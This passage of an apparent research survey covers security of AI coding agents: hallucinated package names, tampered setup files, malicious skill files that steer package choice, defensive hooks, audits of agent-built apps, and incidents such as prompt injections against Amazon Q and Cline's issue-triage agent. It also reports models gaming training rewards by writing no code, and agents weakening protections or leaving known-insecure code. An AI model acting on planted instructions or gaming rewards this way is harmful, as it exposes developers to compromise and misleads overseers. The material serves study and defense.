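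Attackers do not seem to have made much use of this so far. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public during that time, with no detectable effect on registrations. But the models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

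All of these rates are for models answering single questions, whereas an agent can look up a name or notice that an installation failed. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) includes a small control in which a project's code used a package that its documentation did not name. All seven models worked out the correct name in every run, but the control covered only one well-known package. Access to tools does not remove the risk, however. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers used hallucinated names to run code through popular AI assistants.

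### Altered setup instructions

An unregistered name can also come from documentation. In August 2026, researchers found references to unclaimed names in documentation for AI agents on 120 domains, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that the researchers got a Fortune 500 company's agent to contact their server by registering one of these names.

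In their main experiments, published in July 2026, Bagmar and Saraf tested agents on projects whose setup files an attacker had altered. The attacker can edit files such as the README and the manifest, perhaps through a pull request that looks like a documentation fix. The attacker can also publish packages and run a registry, but has no access to the developer's machine. The developer asks the agent to read the project's files, install all dependencies and check that the main module loads.

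The researchers ran 12 scenarios on nine combinations of model and harness, using Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. An agent passed only if it avoided or flagged the problem before installing anything. A later warning counted as a failure because installing a package can run its code. The table pools the results of nine of the scenarios.

| Problem in the setup files | Caught, all combinations | Range across combinations |
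|---|---|---|
| Misspelled package name (2 scenarios) | 538 of 540 (99.6%) | 98% to 100% |
| Plausible variant of a real name, or a misspelling with a cover story (2 scenarios) | 451 of 540 (84%) | 25% to 100% |
| Untrusted registry (4 scenarios, one with two versions) | 157 of 450 (35%) | 2% to 100% |
| Version with a known vulnerability (1 scenario) | 0 of 270 (0%) | 0% |

In the other three scenarios, every agent caught the wrong name when two files disagreed or when an error message suggested the wrong name. The agents caught only 49% of attacks that used a long list of misspelled names.

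Bagmar and Saraf suggest that models recognise misspellings because security advisories often discuss them, whereas many companies have good reasons to use an additional registry. Some registry scenarios used an address on the developer's machine, which an agent could reasonably take for a local copy of the packages. That does not explain all the failures, since in six of the nine combinations the agent also installed the package from an external website in every run.

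The same model could do well in one harness and badly in another. Claude Opus 4.8 caught the local registry in all ten runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot, which the researchers attribute to Claude Code's pause before running a command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the external registry in all ten runs in Copilot but in none of ten in Claude Code, which they attribute to Copilot's security instructions. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment swapped whole harnesses, so it can't show which feature made the difference.

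The 0% for vulnerable versions should be read differently, because the developer had asked the agent to install what the files listed, and projects sometimes keep an old version for compatibility. Installing the old version is therefore defensible, but failing to mention the vulnerability is harder to defend. Opus 4.8 named the vulnerability after installing in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot, and the other seven combinations never did. A warning after installation still helps, because a vulnerable library usually causes no harm until someone attacks the finished software.

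Security instructions helped only with the problems they mentioned. For the three models in Codex, the most specific instruction about package names and sources raised detection of a hidden registry from 0% to 93%, but detection of a vulnerable version stayed at 0%. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to check versions for known vulnerabilities raised its refusals from two of ten runs to all ten.

The study did not test human developers, so it does not show whether agents are worse than people at noticing these problems.

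### Skill files that steer package choice

*Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who spreads a malicious skill file, for example through a public marketplace. A developer installs the file and later makes ordinary coding requests. The attacker wants the model to recommend a particular package and may register that package, but cannot change the model or the developer's requests.

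An attempt succeeded if the chosen package appeared in the model's imports, installation commands or dependency list. The researchers did not measure whether anyone would install it. They tested five open-weight models on four sets of programming prompts.

| Model | Package named, range over the four sets |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 21% to 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% to 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32% to 90% |
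| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 52% to 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 62% to 100% |

The largest model was the easiest to steer, perhaps because it follows instructions better. All five models are small and old by current standards, and they produced single answers instead of working as full agents. Judging by the percentages, some of the test sets had only two or three dozen prompts. For these tests, the researchers optimised the files only for effectiveness, not for looking harmless, so an attack that was harder to notice might succeed less often.

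Three scanners that search files for known patterns failed to identify the skill files as malicious, though one rated them low risk. One of four scanners that used language models detected the files, as did a tool that runs a skill in an isolated environment and monitors its behavior. After the researchers adapted a file to the feedback from those two detectors, one reported no issues and the other lowered its verdict from malicious to suspicious. The adapted file still steered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to the package in 65.5% of tests.

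Scanning a skill file's text may not be enough to identify an attack, because a legitimate file may also tell agents which packages a company prefers. Whether the recommendation is dangerous depends on the package, and the scanner may have no information about it. However, the attack stopped working when the researchers removed or heavily obscured the package name. A working attack therefore probably contains a readable name, and a reviewer could look up each package that a skill file recommends.

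### Checks outside the model

Changing how a model generates its answers has had mixed results. Djire and colleagues gave eight small models information about real packages, which reduced invented package names in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends checking a package after the agent proposes it and before the install command runs. Some harnesses support this through hooks, programs that run at fixed points and can block an action regardless of the model's output.

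Bagmar and Saraf built a hook for Claude Code that inspects Python install commands. It checks whether a package exists, how new it is, whether its name closely resembles another package's, where it comes from and whether the version has a known vulnerability. It caught 10 of the 11 scenarios they tried. It missed the one in which an error message suggested a real but unrelated package, which every agent had refused to install.

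This test favours the hook because the researchers designed it for these scenarios. The hook inspects only the install command, so it can miss packages that an agent installs in other ways. Its name and source checks wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded PyPI packages. The full hook also checks a package's age, so it might raise more false alarms on legitimate new packages.

YUL, which Sharma and colleagues published in November 2026, covers some of the other routes by checking manifests as well as install commands in six package ecosystems. It blocks the change if the agent declares an outdated version or a package that does not exist, and it reports the latest release when the version is outdated. With YUL installed, Opus 5.5 first declared an old version in 42 runs and ended on the latest release in 39 of them (93%). DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54 (96%).

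Two of the five failures involved dependencies declared in a way YUL could not read, and one involved a deliberate choice for compatibility. In the other two, DeepSeek did not trust YUL's message. It treated the message as a possible prompt injection in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs, because the suggested versions were newer than its training data and OpenCode did not identify the message's source. Claude Code instructs the model to treat hook messages as coming from the user, and Opus never objected to them.

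YUL's guarantee against outdated dependencies covers only declarations that YUL can read. It also applies to the version the manifest allows, and the package manager may still install an older one. The guarantee is therefore narrower than Sharma and colleagues' claim that YUL ensures agents never use outdated dependencies.

| Problem | Bagmar and Saraf's hook | YUL |
|---|---|---|
| Known-vulnerable version | Blocks it if the database lists the vulnerability | Blocks it if a newer release exists |
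| Lookalike name | Blocks it if the name is close enough to a real one | Accepts the latest release |
| Invented name, unregistered | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Invented name, registered by an attacker | Blocks it if the package is new or a lookalike | Accepts the latest release |
| Untrusted registry | Blocks it if the command or files reveal it | Has no check for this |

Checking that a package exists gives less protection than it seems to, because the unregistered names it rules out would have failed to install anyway. The dangerous names are the few that someone has registered, and they pass the check. Spracklen and colleagues made this point in 2024. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier flagged 179 of 823 package suggestions from local coding models, and about half of the flagged suggestions named packages that existed on PyPI. It flagged these for suspicious metadata, which does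 not prove that a package is malicious.

Sharma and colleagues also describe commercial tools that block packages listed in a malware database. The hook, YUL and these commercial tools could all let through a new malicious release of a trusted package, because the name and registry are correct and no database lists the release yet. YUL would direct agents to that release if it were the latest. Bagmar and Saraf cite a 2026 attack in which malicious versions of the package LiteLLM had more than 119,000 downloads in under three hours.

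Waiting a few days before adopting new releases would give others time to discover malware, but it would also delay security fixes. A sandbox can protect the developer during installation, but it can't protect the software's users if the malicious package ships with the finished product.

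## Evidence from deployed code and real incidents

Benchmark rates don't show how often agents leave flaws in the software people use, so researchers have looked for flaws in applications built by agents, agents' pull requests and public vulnerability records. These studies found many, but none traced a flaw to text that an attacker had planted.

### Two hundred applications on the open web

In vibe coding, a user describes an application in everyday language and leaves nearly all the design and programming to an agent. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examined 200 such applications open to the public.

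To find vibe-coded projects, the researchers searched GitHub for repositories containing either Claude Code's configuration folder or a line of page code naming Lovable, a platform where users build applications through chat. They found 74,800 and kept the 38,078 that were of reasonable size and contained an actual application or tool. They then checked each project's history for commits (saved sets of changes) that named an agent as an author. A project counted as vibe-coded only if an agent had written the first commit, at least 90% of all commits and at least 90% of the lines. That left 9,041 projects, with a median of 8,254 lines of code and about eight days between the first and last commit.

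Web applications made up 96% of these projects, and 984 of them had a working public address. The researchers drew 200 of the 984 at random. Two agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and GitHub Copilot with GPT-5.3-Codex, audited each application twice, using a different set of security instructions each time.

| Stage | Reports left |
|---|---|
| Four audits of each application | 11,150 |
| Duplicates merged, flaws introduced by people removed | 2,125 |
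| Validation agent traced the code and tried a harmless probe on the live site | 1,287 |
| Two researchers both judged the flaw exploitable | 1,186 |

The validation agent rejected 39% of the candidates it received, and the two researchers rejected 8% of the rest. They rarely overruled the agent, either because it worked well or because its report influenced how they read the code.

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and the average was 5.9 per application. The researchers rated 18% of the vulnerabilities critical and another 47% high. Broken access control, which lets users see or do things they shouldn't, was the most common type and affected 64% of the applications. Injection flaws affected 54%, and faulty login or session checks affected 51.5%. One healthcare provider's site exposed a large amount of customer information. Static analyzers would probably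 have missed many of the access control flaws.

The true number of flaws could be higher. Two outside security researchers reviewed 20 of the repositories without seeing the audit results and found nothing the audits had missed. With a sample this small, the audits could still have missed flaws in up to 15% of repositories, and the reviewers may have overlooked some of the same flaws as the agents. On Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable practice application, the audits found 95.7% of the known flaws.

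Deng and colleagues did not audit any human-written applications, so the 91% is not evidence that agents write less secure software than people do. They cite data from OWASP, a non-profit that ranks the most common web application risks, in which broken access control affects only 3.74% of applications. But they warn against a direct comparison because OWASP's data cover different software and were collected with different detection methods. Four agent audits followed by manual checks may find far more flaws than an ordinary scan. A fair comparison would run the same audits on human-written applications of similar size and purpose. Beginners who rushed a first project online probably left many of the same flaws before agents existed.

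The sample also covers only public repositories that kept their AI markers, and a working address does not show that anyone relied on the site.

### How the flaws got in

Two of the researchers read the code and commit history behind each vulnerability to find out how it arose. In 55.5% of cases, the code broke a security rule that the user had never stated, such as checking permissions on the server. Agents also had difficulty following unstated security rules on LSCBench.

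Other flaws came from the way the projects grew. In 14.7% of cases, something the agent had designed for a demonstration, such as fake encryption, stayed in the public version. Another 9.3% arose because the agent added a protection in one place but not in others. One application required a key for its new functions but left 11 older ones open. In 8.4%, the agent had weakened a protection to remove a visible error. One login page went live without checking passwords, although a comment in the code marked the check as still to be added.

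Only nine of the 1,186 vulnerabilities followed an insecure instruction that the researchers could find in the repository. This count would include cases where an attacker planted the instruction there, but an instruction that reached the agent through a chat or a web page would usually leave no trace in the repository.

Deng and colleagues then selected 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its earlier state and asked an agent for the same feature again. They changed one thing at a time and ran each set-up three times per vulnerability, for 210 runs per row:

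| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Baseline: GPT-5.6 Terra, short request from a non-expert | 25.7% |
| Request says the code must be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Harness includes a skill file on security | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
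| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

Every task had already produced the flaw once, so the 25.7% is not a general flaw rate. The differences between rows are more informative, though differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Mentioning production more than halved the rate, even though it named no security problem. This suggests that the agent could often avoid the flaw but that a short request did not prompt it to. The detailed request raised the rate by 20 points. The agent's traces suggest that it followed the technical instructions literally and used less of its own judgment.

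In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw returned, the agent recognised the risk while working but left the insecure code in place, often with a comment or warning. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested also recognised most of the flaws they had copied, but only when asked afterwards.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes how DryRun Security, which sells a code review tool, had three agents build two applications through 30 pull requests. DryRun's tool found at least one flaw in 26 of the pull requests. The agents wrote rate-limiting code in every project, but none connected it to the application.

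### Agents' security work on established projects

Vibe-coded applications often have no reviewer, but maintainers of established projects can reject an agent's work. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied maintainers' decisions on 33,596 agent-written pull requests from popular GitHub repositories, the same collection that Singla and colleagues used to study dependencies. The pull requests date from late 2024 to September 2025, so they reflect older models.

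The researchers searched pull request titles and descriptions for words such as "vulnerability" and "password", then read the 2,598 matches. They confirmed 1,293 as security work, or 3.85% of all pull requests in the dataset. The largest groups were the 554 that added security features, such as login systems, and the 506 that fixed vulnerabilities. Fewer changed configuration or compliance files (134) or updated dependencies (113). Most of the security pull requests also restructured existing code, and more than half added or changed tests.

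Among the agent-written pull requests they had decided on, maintainers merged 61.5% of the security-related ones and 77.3% of the others. The median time to close was 3.9 hours for security-related pull requests and less than seven minutes for the others, and they received an average of 2.5 and 1.0 comments, respectively. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that reviewers examine agents' security work more closely.

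The merge rates are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem:

| Agent | Security-related, merged | Other, merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 76.5% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 58.6% | 73.6% |
| Devin | 52.1% | 55.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 49.6% | 55.5% |
| All five | 61.5% | 77.3% |

The overall gap in merge rates between security-related and other pull requests, 15.8 percentage points, is wider than the gap for any single agent. Codex, which had the highest merge rates, opened about two thirds of all pull requests but only about a fifth of the security-related ones. If the other pull requests had come from the same mix of agents as the security-related ones, the gap would be about four points.

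Acceptance also varied with description length. Among pull requests with descriptions of up to 69 words, maintainers accepted 86% of the security-related ones and 84% of the rest. Among those with longer descriptions, they accepted 53.4% and 60.2%, respectively. Codex tended to write short descriptions, so the effect of description length overlaps with the effect of the agent.

The comparison with human developers needs the same caution because the researchers did not match the tasks. Maintainers of these repositories merged 79.2% of 634 security-related pull requests by human developers, compared with 61.5% for agents, but Codex's rate of 86.6% was higher than the human rate.

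A merged change may still be insecure, because the researchers studied what maintainers accepted and did not test the code. Half of Codex's security-related pull requests closed within about four minutes. The developer may have checked the code before opening the pull request, or nobody may have checked it closely. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) tested the code of 675 security-related pull requests with the static analyzer Semgrep. It reports warnings for 41.7% of Cursor's undecided pull requests and 11.1% of its accepted ones. This difference is consistent with maintainers holding back risky changes, but only 12 of Cursor's pull requests were undecided.

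### Counting CVEs from AI tools

Researchers can also work backwards from disclosed vulnerabilities. *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker run by the Georgia Tech security lab SSLab, lists 78 vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced, 43 of them critical or high in severity. The count covers 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026. The tracker labels them all CVEs, although at least one has only a GitHub advisory number.

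About Vibe Security Radar describes the lab's method. The lab starts with a public advisory and finds the commit that fixed the vulnerability. It then uses git blame to find the earlier commit that last changed each affected line. Software checks that commit for signs of about 40 AI tools, such as a line naming Claude as co-author or a bot's email address. Finally, the lab uses a language model to assess whether the commit introduced the flaw or merely touched the same file.

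This method misses most cases in which an AI tool leaves no signature or a developer removes it. The tracker also needs a public fix, and only 24% of the 46,831 advisories it scanned had one. It can't count flaws in closed-source software or flaws that nobody has reported. The lab therefore calls its numbers "a strict lower bound". They are a lower bound on AI-introduced vulnerabilities as long as few of the listed cases are wrong, but the lab acknowledges that git blame can point to the wrong commit and that the language model can misjudge borderline cases.

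The 78 cases among 46,831 advisories (0.17%) understate the share of vulnerabilities that AI tools caused, because the other advisories include an unknown number in which AI wrote the code without leaving a trace. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the project's founder, Hanqing Zhao, estimates the true number at 400 to 700 in open-source software. His example is OpenClaw, an AI agent project with more than 300 advisories. Its developers relied heavily on vibe coding but removed most of the markers of AI use, so the lab could confirm only about 20 cases. The estimate depends on how typical such projects are.

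Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports about 18 cases over seven months of 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026, about seven times as many per month. Greater use of AI tools could explain the rise. If the amount of marked AI code also grew sevenfold, the number of flaws per line would be unchanged. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code alone accounted for more than 4% of public commits on GitHub in one month and that its share was still growing.

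A few heavily examined projects can also skew the total. Five of the ten most recent entries on the tracker's page concern OpenClaw. Comparisons between tools are just as unreliable. Claude Code appears most often, but it normally signs its commits, whereas Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace.

Even an intact signature shows only that an agent took part. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which looks for agents in commits that fix vulnerabilities, treats its matches as candidates because anyone can write anything in a commit's metadata. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) adds that people and AI tools often write alternating parts of the same code. In one of its examples, Copilot introduced a command injection risk into a networking tool, and a later commit, also written with Copilot's help, removed it. Counting only the first commit would miss the tool's part in the repair.

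### Attacks on the users of coding agents

Attackers have turned coding agents, or the software around them, against users in several confirmed incidents.

In July 2025, an outsider used the public repository of Amazon's Q Developer extension for Visual Studio Code to get a prompt into version 1.84.0. The prompt contained instructions for the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a syntax error had kept the prompt from running and that no customer resources were affected. The company revoked the credentials involved and released a clean version.

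In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular JavaScript build tool, on npm. The code stole credentials from developers who installed it and prompted any coding agents it found on their machines to search for sensitive files. It then posted the results in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. The malicious versions were removed within hours, and the maintainers replaced their publishing credentials.

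The third incident began with an AI agent that Cline, which makes a coding agent of the same name, used to sort incoming GitHub issues. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* explains that any GitHub user could start this agent by opening an issue, and that it had permission to run commands and edit files. The security researcher Adnan Khan publicly disclosed the weakness on 9 February 2026. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to a single issue with a prompt injection in its title.

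On 17 February, someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the release differed from the previous one only in a script that also installed OpenClaw. Cline says the release delivered no malicious code, since OpenClaw is a legitimate project. Users still got a program they had not asked for that can act on their machines. About eight hours later, Cline released a corrected version, marked the altered one as deprecated and revoked the token.

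In all three cases, the attackers wrote or altered the harmful material themselves and used an agent to gain access, search for data or carry out commands. As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of an outsider getting a coding agent to write a vulnerability that someone then exploited. Experiments such as SWExploit and SWEADV remain the main evidence that such an attack could work.

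The absence of a public case is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened. To identify one, an investigator would have to find the exploited flaw, show that an agent wrote it, and trace it to text an attacker planted. A successful malicious bug report would look like an ordinary one, and the resulting flaw would seem accidental. Vibe Security Radar tries to determine whether an agent wrote a flaw, but does not try to trace the flaw to planted text.

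### How closely people check

Human review is often the last protection against such a flaw, but there seems to be no controlled study of how many flaws reviewers catch in patches written by current agents. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still called for controlled and field studies of how AI-written pull requests affect reviewers' fatigue and their tendency to trust automation.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking closely. Reviewing the code would not protect them from an attack like the one in CIPR, where the harm occurs while the agent is working. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without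 close review more often than those who did not. They may use agents more, which would give them more chances to hear of incidents and to tire of approval prompts.

The researchers kept the 203 responses from an initial 583 after removing bots, duplicates and people who had answered too fast, and they did not intend the sample to be representative. *SWE-chat* (2026), which used recorded sessions with real users, found that agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41% of cases. Claude Code and similar agents asked a clarifying question in only 3% of turns, so users had to notice most problems on their own. About 40% of the code agents produced never reached a commit, but this figure does not measure how much was discarded for security reasons.

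*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tested whether reviewers behave differently when they believe that AI wrote the code. The controlled experiment tracked reviewers' eye movements as they read code labelled as either AI-generated or not. People had written all of it, so any difference came from the label. As the title indicates, reviewers spent more time on code with the AI label but did not examine it differently. Because the experiment included no agent-written code, it cannot show whether flaws in such code are harder to spot.

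Other experiments, unlike the field studies, compare people working with and without an assistant. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) had 44 professional developers solve programming tasks involving security functions, some with GitHub Copilot and some without. Copilot helped them write working code, particularly on the harder tasks, but nobody produced a fully secure solution with or without it. The developers knew the researchers would evaluate security, yet only a few raised it when working with Copilot, and many did not realise their code was insecure. Because everyone failed by the strictest measure, that measure cannot show whether Copilot made security better or worse.

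Older experiments had conflicting results. *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (2026) describes a study, first published in 2022, in which 58 student programmers wrote a shopping list program in C, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted group introduced critical security flaws at a rate at most 10% higher than the control group. In another early experiment, which Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite, participants with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that it was secure. In both experiments, the assistant suggested code while a person was writing the program, so neither result applies directly to developers who receive a finished patch from an agent.

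## Training agents to write secure code by default

Since people often approve an agent's work without looking closely, researchers have tried to train models to write secure code even when nobody asks for it. Static analyzers rate the trained models' code as much safer, but the gains are usually smaller when tests attack the running program and also check that it works. Most of the evidence comes from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters that answered a single request. Of the training methods described here, only AuraForge has results from full agents working in a repository.

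### Why ordinary training leaves security out

Public training data for coding agents consists mostly of tasks with functional tests. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares four such collections, the largest with about 50,000 tasks, and notes that they lack security requirements.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times and a program gives every attempt a reward *r*. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares the attempts at a task by calculating an advantage for each:

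advantage = (*r* − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model writes the archive import eight times, and all eight versions pass the functional tests but only three check the stored file names. Every attempt earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the three secure versions. If the check sometimes broke an ordinary import, training would favour leaving it out.

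User requests seldom fill this gap, because they describe a feature rather than who may read which file. But some models wrote more secure code on LSCBench when given a security reminder, so they can do better than their default. To change the default, training needs tasks where security matters and a judge that can tell secure solutions from insecure ones.

### Learning from fixed vulnerabilities

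The earliest methods used pairs of functions from before and after a security fix. SVEN (2023) left the model unchanged and learned a set of numbers that steer it towards secure code when placed before the prompt. SafeCoder (2024) fine-tuned the model on 465 security examples covering 23 types of weakness, mixed with ordinary programming instructions. ProSec (2024) used a language model to create the pairs and trained the target model to prefer the fixed version in each pair.

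SVEN slightly reduced the models' ability to write working code. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeQL rated 93.7% of a 2.7B model's completions secure with SVEN. The model's first-try pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, fell from 14.0% to 11.7%.

Language models normally can't take back text they have already produced. *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method, Stream of Revision, which trains models to correct themselves while writing. The model interrupts itself with a special marker, copies out the flawed passage and writes a replacement, which software swaps in before the user sees the code. About 1,000 real fixes in C and C++ were enough to teach this behaviour. The table compares the method with older ones on a 7B Qwen model, using static checkers in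 six languages to measure security and HumanEval exercises in C and C++ to test whether the code works.

| Training method | Code rated secure | Functional pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 50.8% |
| SafeCoder | 73.3% | 53.7% |
| ProSec | 71.7% | 44.2% |
| Stream of Revision | 75.7% | 54.8% |

Learning to revise seems to make the model's code more secure. A model trained only on the fixed functions had 66.5% of its C code rated secure, compared with 73.8% for the model that learned to revise. Revising added only about 7% to the length of the output. However, the model revised only one of its HumanEval answers, compared with 19% of its answers on the security benchmark, so the functional pass rate is weak evidence of whether revised code still works.

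Other groups got quite different results when they retested the older methods. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that SafeCoder reduced a 7B Qwen model's pass rate on a stricter version of HumanEval from 79.9% to 62.1%, and ProSec reduced it to 59.5%. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) found that SafeCoder reduced a 14B model's pass rate from 79.9% to 48.8%, while ProSec raised it to 82.3%. All three groups were testing these methods as rivals to their own. The choice of model and training settings may also explain much of the disagreement, so no single figure describes how either method affects functionality.

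Model editing directly changes a small part of a model's weights, which can take less than two minutes. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested it on single completions from models with 3B to 8B parameters. With the DINM method, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's valid code that CodeQL rated secure rose from 67.7% to 79.2% for the nine types of weakness in the editing data, and from 53.6% to 60.6% for 17 other types. But the model's first-try pass rate on HumanEval fell from 38.1% to 24.0% at the least random sampling setting.

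A second method, UltraEdit, left that model's pass rate almost unchanged but reduced DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's from 46.7% to 31.1%. SafeEdit adds a round of functional training after UltraEdit. Across eight models, this raised the pass rate by 12 to 16 percentage points over UltraEdit alone while keeping most of the security gain. Some of the increase may come from the extra programming practice rather than from repairing the damage UltraEdit caused.

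### Teaching security rules

Liu, Diwan and colleagues argue that models should learn security rules explicitly instead of inferring them from examples. Their method, PurpCode, adapts deliberative alignment, which OpenAI proposed for teaching models to reason about written safety policies.

In the first stage, the model answers requests with the relevant rules in its prompt. For example, a request to load a YAML file comes with a reminder to use the safe loader. The researchers keep the answers that pass automatic checks and fine-tune the model on them, so that it learns to recall the rules itself. The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 78,000 security-related coding prompts and 46,000 ordinary ones, along with other safety tasks. The researchers score the ordinary programs with functional tests and the security-related ones with Amazon's static analyzer CodeGuru, so a security-related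 program can earn the full reward even if it doesn't work.

The model soon learned to earn the reward more easily by writing no code, since an empty answer contains no vulnerabilities. The researchers then reserved the full reward for answers that contained secure code. A refusal still earned 0.8, because the training also included malicious requests that the model should refuse.

The table shows their results for single answers from a 14B Qwen model.

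| Benchmark | What it measures | Untrained | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | Security, by CodeGuru | 64.9% | 74.4% | 75.5% | 76.6% |
| CodeLMSec | Security, by CodeQL | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 98.4% |
| CWEval, Python tasks | Function and security together | 48.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| HumanEval+ | Function | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.3% | 82.4% |
| MBPP+ | Function | 68.5% | 59.0% | 70.9% | 66.4% |

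PurpCode's scores from the two analyzers rose by 12 and 59 percentage points, but its joint score on CWEval rose by only 4. All four CWEval rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 tasks, so the gain was probably a single task. SafeCoder's high security scores are due in large part to refusals. The model it produced answered only 26.3% of harmless security-related requests, compared with 90.1% for the model before SafeCoder training.

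### How a model can earn the reward without being secure

Suppose a model learns to write the archive import, and its reward is half functional score and half security score. The table gives the reward for five possible programs under three kinds of judge.

| Program | Half functional tests, half analyzer | Half functional tests, half exploit test | Reward only if both tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
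| Checks every file name correctly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| No check, in a form the analyzer flags | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| No check, in a form the analyzer misses | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Leaves out the import feature | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Has a check that stops only the tested attack | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

When the analyzer checks security, the third program gets the same reward as the secure one, so training doesn't push a model that finds it toward the real fix. Using an exploit test instead removes that reward, but a program that leaves out the feature still gets half, the same as a working import with the flaw. Rewarding only programs that pass both tests removes the reward for leaving out the feature too.

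Under the stricter rule, a weak model may fail every attempt at a hard task, in which case it gets zero reward each time and learns nothing. The last program also earns the full reward under every judge.

An analyzer can also fail to provide any training signal. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) used a reward that weighted a functional score at 0.6 and a security score from Bandit at 0.4. In a pilot evaluation, Bandit flagged nothing in any program, so every program got the full security score, which would give a model no way to learn which programs are safer.

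### A learned judge

Wu, Du and colleagues replaced the analyzer with a language model trained to detect vulnerabilities. In their method, SecCoderX, this 8B model checks each program for one named type of weakness. It averaged 59% precision and 81% recall on four detection benchmarks, so about four in ten of its warnings were wrong.

SecCoderX uses no functional tests in training, because writing them for 24,000 prompts would cost too much. Instead, it compares each program with the one the model wrote before training and rewards similar length and structure. This discourages the model from deleting the requested feature, but a program with similar length and structure can still be broken.

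On single completions from a 7B Qwen model, the share of secure programs rose from 47.6% to 54.0%, while the functional score fell from 57.3% to 56.3%. A joint score, which gives partial credit to secure programs that pass some of their tests, rose from 32.5% to 35.8%. The paper describes this improvement as about 10%, which is the relative increase.

These figures average two benchmarks, one of which uses a language model to judge whether the code works. On CWEval, which runs the code, the joint score rose by 1.4 percentage points for the 7B Qwen model and 3.9 for a 3B one, and fell by 0.9 for CodeLlama 7B. With 119 tasks and one attempt at each, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

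### Rewards from attacks on the program

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* presents FALCON, which bases the reward on how new code behaves under attack. One model writes short scripts that call the code with hostile input. FALCON discards scripts that replace the code or perform the harmful operation themselves. It runs the rest and applies fixed rules to the record of each run to detect crashes and signs of 33 types of weakness.

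During training, a program loses the security half of its reward only if these rules detect a harmful event. This protects secure code from false alarms, but a vulnerable program also keeps that half if the attacks are too weak to expose its flaw.

The researchers trained 3B and 7B Qwen models with different security judges. Half of the reward came from the security judge and half from functional tests. REAL is a static-analysis reward, and SecCodePRM is a learned one. The table shows how often a single completion was both correct and secure on tests not used in training.

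| Security judge | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every model improved on the measure used to train it. But when the 3B model trained with REAL or SecCodePRM alone, its reward kept rising while its correct-and-secure rate eventually fell, even though functional tests made up half the reward throughout. Because this rate combines correctness and security, it doesn't show how much each contributed to the differences.

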